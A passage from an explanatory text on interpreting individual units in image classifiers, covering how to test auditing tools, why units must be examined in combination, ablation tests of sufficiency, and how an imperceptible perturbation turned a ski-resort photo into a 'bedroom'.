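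An auditor would want to know whether such a tool beats ordinary testing. The SemanticLens user study, with over 218 participants, compared computed scores for how clear or mixed a unit is with people's judgments, so it doesn't answer this question. A direct test would give two groups of auditors the same networks and the same time. One group would have the unit-level tools, and the other would have only photographs and the networks' outputs. Some of the networks should have no planted fault, so that false alarms count against a tool. The group without the tools might do quite well. Casper and colleagues point out that someone who already has suitable photographs may learn as much from how the network classifies them.

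### From checked units to a single decision

Even if every unit in a layer has a label that has passed its checks, explaining why the network called a photograph a bedroom still requires knowing how the units work together. If the "bedroom" score is the larger of two units' activations, and both are 5, removing either unit leaves the score at 5, so each seems useless when tested alone. Removing both takes the score to 0. If the score is instead the smaller of the two activations, removing either unit takes it to 0, and the separate losses add up to 10, twice the actual score. A layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs to test, and larger groups soon become too numerous to test.

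The explanation also has to account for enough of the decision. One can test this by keeping only the units it mentions and checking whether the score for this photograph stays about the same. The experiment that kept 20 units for ski resorts comes close, but it measured accuracy over many photographs, and a network can keep giving the right answer for different reasons. Setting the other 492 units to zero also gives the later layers input that no photograph would produce, so the result may not describe how they normally work. Even a complete account of one layer would not explain what made its units respond.

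The labels hold only for the kinds of images on which someone has checked them. When Bau and colleagues altered a photograph of a ski resort too slightly for people to notice, the network classified it as a bedroom. The units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, while those for beds, heads and sofas became more active in places where none of these appeared. Across 1,000 such attacks, the units that changed most were those that mattered most to the original category and the false one. Knowing the units' roles helped explain how the attack worked, but someone who trusted the labels would have wrongly concluded that the network had detected a bed.
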